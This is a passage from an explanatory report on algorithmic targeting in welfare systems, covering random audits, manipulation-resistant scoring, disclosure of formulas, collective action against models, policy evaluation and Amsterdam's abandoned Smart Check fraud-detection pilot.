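| 1,600 | 160 | 10% ± 1.5 points |
| 6,400 | 640 | 10% ± 0.7 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many investigations. The size of a group hardly matters if the group is much larger than the sample, so a minority of 50,000 people needs about as big a sample as a majority of 500,000. Comparing groups takes more data. With 400 people from each, the margin on the difference is about 4.2 points, too wide to detect a gap of 3 points.

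An office can keep using its model to choose whom to investigate, and also investigate a random sample of the people the model did not pick. Suppose it investigates the 100 highest-scoring of 1,000 claimants and finds 32 violations. It also investigates a random 45 of the other 900, or one in 20, and finds 9. Each of those 9 represents 20 people, so the estimated total is 32 + 9 × 20 = 212 violations, or about 21 per cent of claimants. The next model can be trained with the same weights, counting each claimant in the random sample 20 times and each of the 100 highest-scoring claimants once. Ensign and colleagues' correction for police patrols follows similar logic.

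The main drawback of random audits is the burden on people who have done nothing wrong. At a fraud rate of 10 per cent, they make up 360 of every 400 people in the sample, and investigators may demand their bank statements or suspend their payments. Audits that have no consequences for the people selected do less harm, but they recover no money. In child protection, the equivalent of a random audit would be to withhold help from randomly chosen children, which no agency should do when it thinks they are in danger. A lottery is easier to defend when a programme already has too few places.

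Random selection also doesn't stop investigators from searching some people's files more thoroughly than others'. If they do, the audit will reproduce the difference. Hiding the scores from investigators would at least stop them from searching harder because a score was high.

### Scores that withstand manipulation

If people change their behaviour to get a better score, an office can choose a formula that allows for it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, treat each person as weighing the reward for a higher score against the trouble of changing. Suppose a programme pays one shilling per point, and its formula adds β points for every text message someone sends. Sending k more texts than usual costs the person ck²/2 in effort, where c is larger for people who find it harder. They stop when one more text would cost as much as it earns, which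 gives

extra texts = β/c, and extra points = β²/c

If β is 2, someone with c = 0.5 sends 4 extra texts and gains 8 points, while someone more adept, with c = 0.1, sends 20 and gains 40. If everyone gained 8 points, the office could subtract 8 from every score and predict as well as before, though people would still have wasted their effort. The predictions get worse because some people are better at manipulation than others. Halving β to 1 cuts the gains to a quarter, or 2 and 10 points.

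An ordinary regression chooses the weights that best fit people's past behaviour, x. The manipulation-resistant version chooses the weights that will fit best once people have responded, by minimising

average of (y − β₀ − β(x + β/c))²

It therefore moves weight from features that are easy to change to ones that are hard to change, even if the latter predicted less well in the old data. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how standard methods can fail, the best predictor was also the easiest to manipulate:

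| Formula | Squared error if nobody responds | Squared error after people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Retrained three times | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Manipulation-resistant | 9.2 | 1.94 |
| Manipulation-resistant, with costs misjudged | 6.9 | 10.8 |

Retraining eventually produced a stable formula, but only after a thousand versions and only when it used the data from every earlier round. Training on the latest round alone made the formula keep swinging back and forth.

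They then tested the method on 1,557 people in and around Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, similar to the apps that many Kenyan lenders use to decide who gets a loan. After some weeks without incentives, the researchers paid randomly chosen people to change one habit, for instance 3 shillings for each text they sent, up to 250 shillings. They used the responses to estimate how hard each habit was to change. People could change outgoing messages and calls more easily than incoming ones, and the average level of an activity more easily than how much it varied. Someone at the 90th percentile of skill found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

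In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers varied how much they revealed about the formula. Full disclosure reduced the predictive performance of standard formulas by 23 per cent on average, but that of manipulation-resistant formulas by only about 8 per cent. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the paper, still uses the Kenyan experiment as its main test.

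These formulas were not very accurate to begin with. Phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in people's incomes, and about 2 per cent of the variation in their intelligence test scores. The stakes were also small compared with years of welfare payments. The method needs an experiment to measure how hard it is to game a formula, and this may get easier as people discover new tricks. It also does not cover behaviour that improves the outcome itself, such as studying for an exam.

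It also doesn't stop officials from altering the entries. The 2020 paper cites research by Paul Niehaus and colleagues (2013), who found that when officials can be corrupt, adding poverty indicators can make targeting worse because eligibility becomes harder to verify. Indonesia's long list of questions may have discouraged households from lying, but a long list can also make a clerk's dishonesty harder to detect.

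### Secrecy and the right to contest a decision

The alternative is to keep the formula secret and retrain it now and then. The strongest evidence for this comes from Colombia, where a sharp drop in the distribution of poverty scores appeared only after officials had learned the formula. Someone who knows the weights can work out which false answer would most easily change the score, and the people best placed to do so may not be the poorest.

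But a secret formula can leak, and the office may take years to notice that people have worked it out. A family whose file wrongly lists a second house also cannot correct the error if it doesn't know that the office counts houses. European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them.

A person contesting a decision needs to know what data the office used and how they affected the result, but she doesn't need to know the weights before she applies. An office could therefore publish a list of its inputs and explain each result afterwards. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, a public entry on a welfare model that Amsterdam tested, comes close to publishing such a list. It gives the sources of data, the human checks and the impact assessments, but not the weights. This approach would not keep the weights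 secret forever, because rejected applicants can compare their explanations.

In the Kenyan experiment, disclosure reduced predictive performance by at most about 8 per cent, and an office can reduce that loss by choosing features that are hard to fake. A claimant who loses her benefit has no comparable way to make up for not knowing why. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger than the case for secrecy where a mistake can cost someone their income.

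### Categories with dates and versions

Letting people choose their own race means census-takers don't have to guess it, but self-identification is not always the right measure. If an employer rejects applicants who look Black to him, researchers studying his decisions need to know how he saw the applicants, which may differ from how they identify themselves. People also have a reason to choose a category that brings benefits, as they did under Punjab's land law. Allowing several answers means people don't have to pick one when more than one applies, but analysts then have to group many small combinations.

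Officials can also revise a category together with the people in it, who may know distinctions the officials have missed. Native Hawaiians got separate statistics this way. But the people who take part may not speak for everyone in the category, as the dispute over "profound autism" shows.

Data on a category can become hard to compare over time whether or not its definition is revised. The usual objection to frequent revision is that a model cannot learn a ten-year pattern from a category that changes every three years, and that a new definition can look like a trend. A fixed definition can also become outdated, as with the American poverty line, which has kept its multiplier from 1955 while household budgets have changed.

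Revising a category does much less damage if officials record which version applied and code some people under both the old and new versions. Suppose an office splits code A into A1 and A2, and staff recode a random sample of 1,000 old files, of which 300 become A1 and 700 become A2. A past total of 50,000 then converts to about 15,000 and 35,000, give or take 1,400. The same proportions apply to other years only if the mix of A1 and A2 was the same, so a long series needs samples from several dates.

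A conversion table gives only a 30 per cent chance that any one old file belongs in A1. If the office kept the original answer as well as the code, staff may be able to recode the file from that answer. Keeping the answers takes storage, recoding takes staff time, and answers in people's own words can make those people easier to identify.

### Appeals and collective action

Appeals correct individual mistakes, and an office can put the corrections into its training data. But people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose an office wrongly marks 100 people in each of two groups as fraudsters, and 50 in the first group but only 10 in the second appeal successfully. The records still contain 50 false marks for the first group and 90 for the second, so a retrained model may rate the second as riskier. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right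 of appeal also raised benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions only slightly.

People can also act together. In *algorithmic collective action*, they coordinate changes to their own data to influence a model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention work on promoting lesser-known musicians by reordering playlists. In the basic strategy, members add a rare signal to their data, such as a hidden watermark in a video, and attach the label they want the model to learn. If α is the share of the population that takes part, and ξ is how often the signal occurs in ordinary data, the chance that the model gives the desired label to a record with the signal is

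S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ

If 1 per cent of people take part and the signal occurs in 0.1 per cent of ordinary records, the chance is at least 1 − 99 × 0.001, or about 90 per cent. If only 0.2 per cent take part, it is at least 50 per cent. A tiny group can succeed because its records only have to outnumber the other records with the signal.

The benefit depends on how much the prediction matters. If being promoted by a platform adds $100 to a video's revenue, and the signal is at most half as common as the group's members, each member gains at least $50 on average.

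The theorem assumes perfect coordination. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that noise in a group's data can matter more than the group's size. A group of 0.25 per cent with 10 per cent noise did better than one of 0.5 per cent with 40 per cent noise. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) lets members estimate their influence from their own pooled data. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends such estimates to several groups that know only part of each other's plans.

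Welfare claimants have much less room to do this than people who upload videos, because the welfare office chooses the fields on the form and assigns the labels. Weaker versions of the theorem cover groups that cannot change labels, but a claimant who deliberately gives a false answer may be committing fraud.

### Testing the whole policy

A model that predicts well can still achieve nothing if staff ignore it or the help offered does not work. A model can also predict worse than its developers report. The developers of a widely used American warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, reported an AUC above 0.80. When outside researchers tested the system, it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients, as Liu and colleagues note.

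Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, argue that evaluators should therefore test the change in policy, not only the prediction. They should compare decisions and outcomes with the system to those without it:

effect = average outcome with the system − average outcome without it

An office can estimate the effect of using the scores by choosing at random which cases or branches use them. Choosing branches is safer if caseworkers who see some scores would apply what they learn to other cases. Comparing outcomes with and without the scores includes indirect effects, such as those of extra work and mistrust. But a one-year trial cannot detect a feedback loop that takes five years to reach the training data.

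Raji and colleagues also question whether help should go to the people at highest risk. A rain forecast is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella because everyone knows what umbrellas do, but the effect of a social programme is usually less certain. Suppose a programme has 100 places for tenants at risk of losing their homes. It reduces the risk from 60 to 55 per cent for type A tenants and from 40 to 20 per cent for type B tenants. Giving all the places to type A would save 5 homes, compared with 20 for type B.

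Ranking by benefit saves more homes but leaves the people in most danger without help, so choosing how to rank tenants depends on values as well as data. This also suggests that type A tenants need a stronger programme. Raji and colleagues cite work in which expanding access did more good than improving predictions.

Some critics think governments should not use such models on welfare claimants at all. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, told Cursor (*Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*) that you can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. She finds it difficult to say whether the models should be banned, but suggests that it may be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

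### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried more of these remedies than most cities. It began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over an algorithm used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what the city did differently.

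Caseworkers screened every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong in more than half of them. The city wanted a model to do the screening, so that investigators would check fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of them. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Its designers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte, among others, approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, objected. The council persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop the project altogether. It wrote that the algorithm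 was "disproportionate" because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

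In 2022 the city ran the first model on recent applications, and experts rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Whether the model was fair depended on the measure:

| First model | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
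| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. A model that makes mistakes could not have equalised the third measure as well. The figures imply that 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of others had nothing to investigate. If the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of all applicants in each group, it would flag 19 per cent of the blameless Dutch applicants and 25 per cent of the blameless others.

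By the city's measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and it did the reverse among the rest. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other people, which the city had not checked, grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model might still treat groups such as migrant women unfairly.

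In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the right ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low, since errors were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. The bias had also reversed, which was harder to explain. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-citizens.

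Some of this may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 16.5 per cent of them and 13.5 per cent of the men. The women's rate would be 22 per cent higher, but the margin of error on the 3-point gap would be about 3.5 points. A larger trial could have settled the question, and the project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted roughly another 12 months. A randomised comparison would also have helped. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two, although Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications.

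In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a biased algorithm. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city then let outsiders check the work without breaking privacy law. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how Lighthouse Reports sent tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals.

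De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it meant going back to caseworkers whom the city had also found to be biased. The city promised a report on that bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
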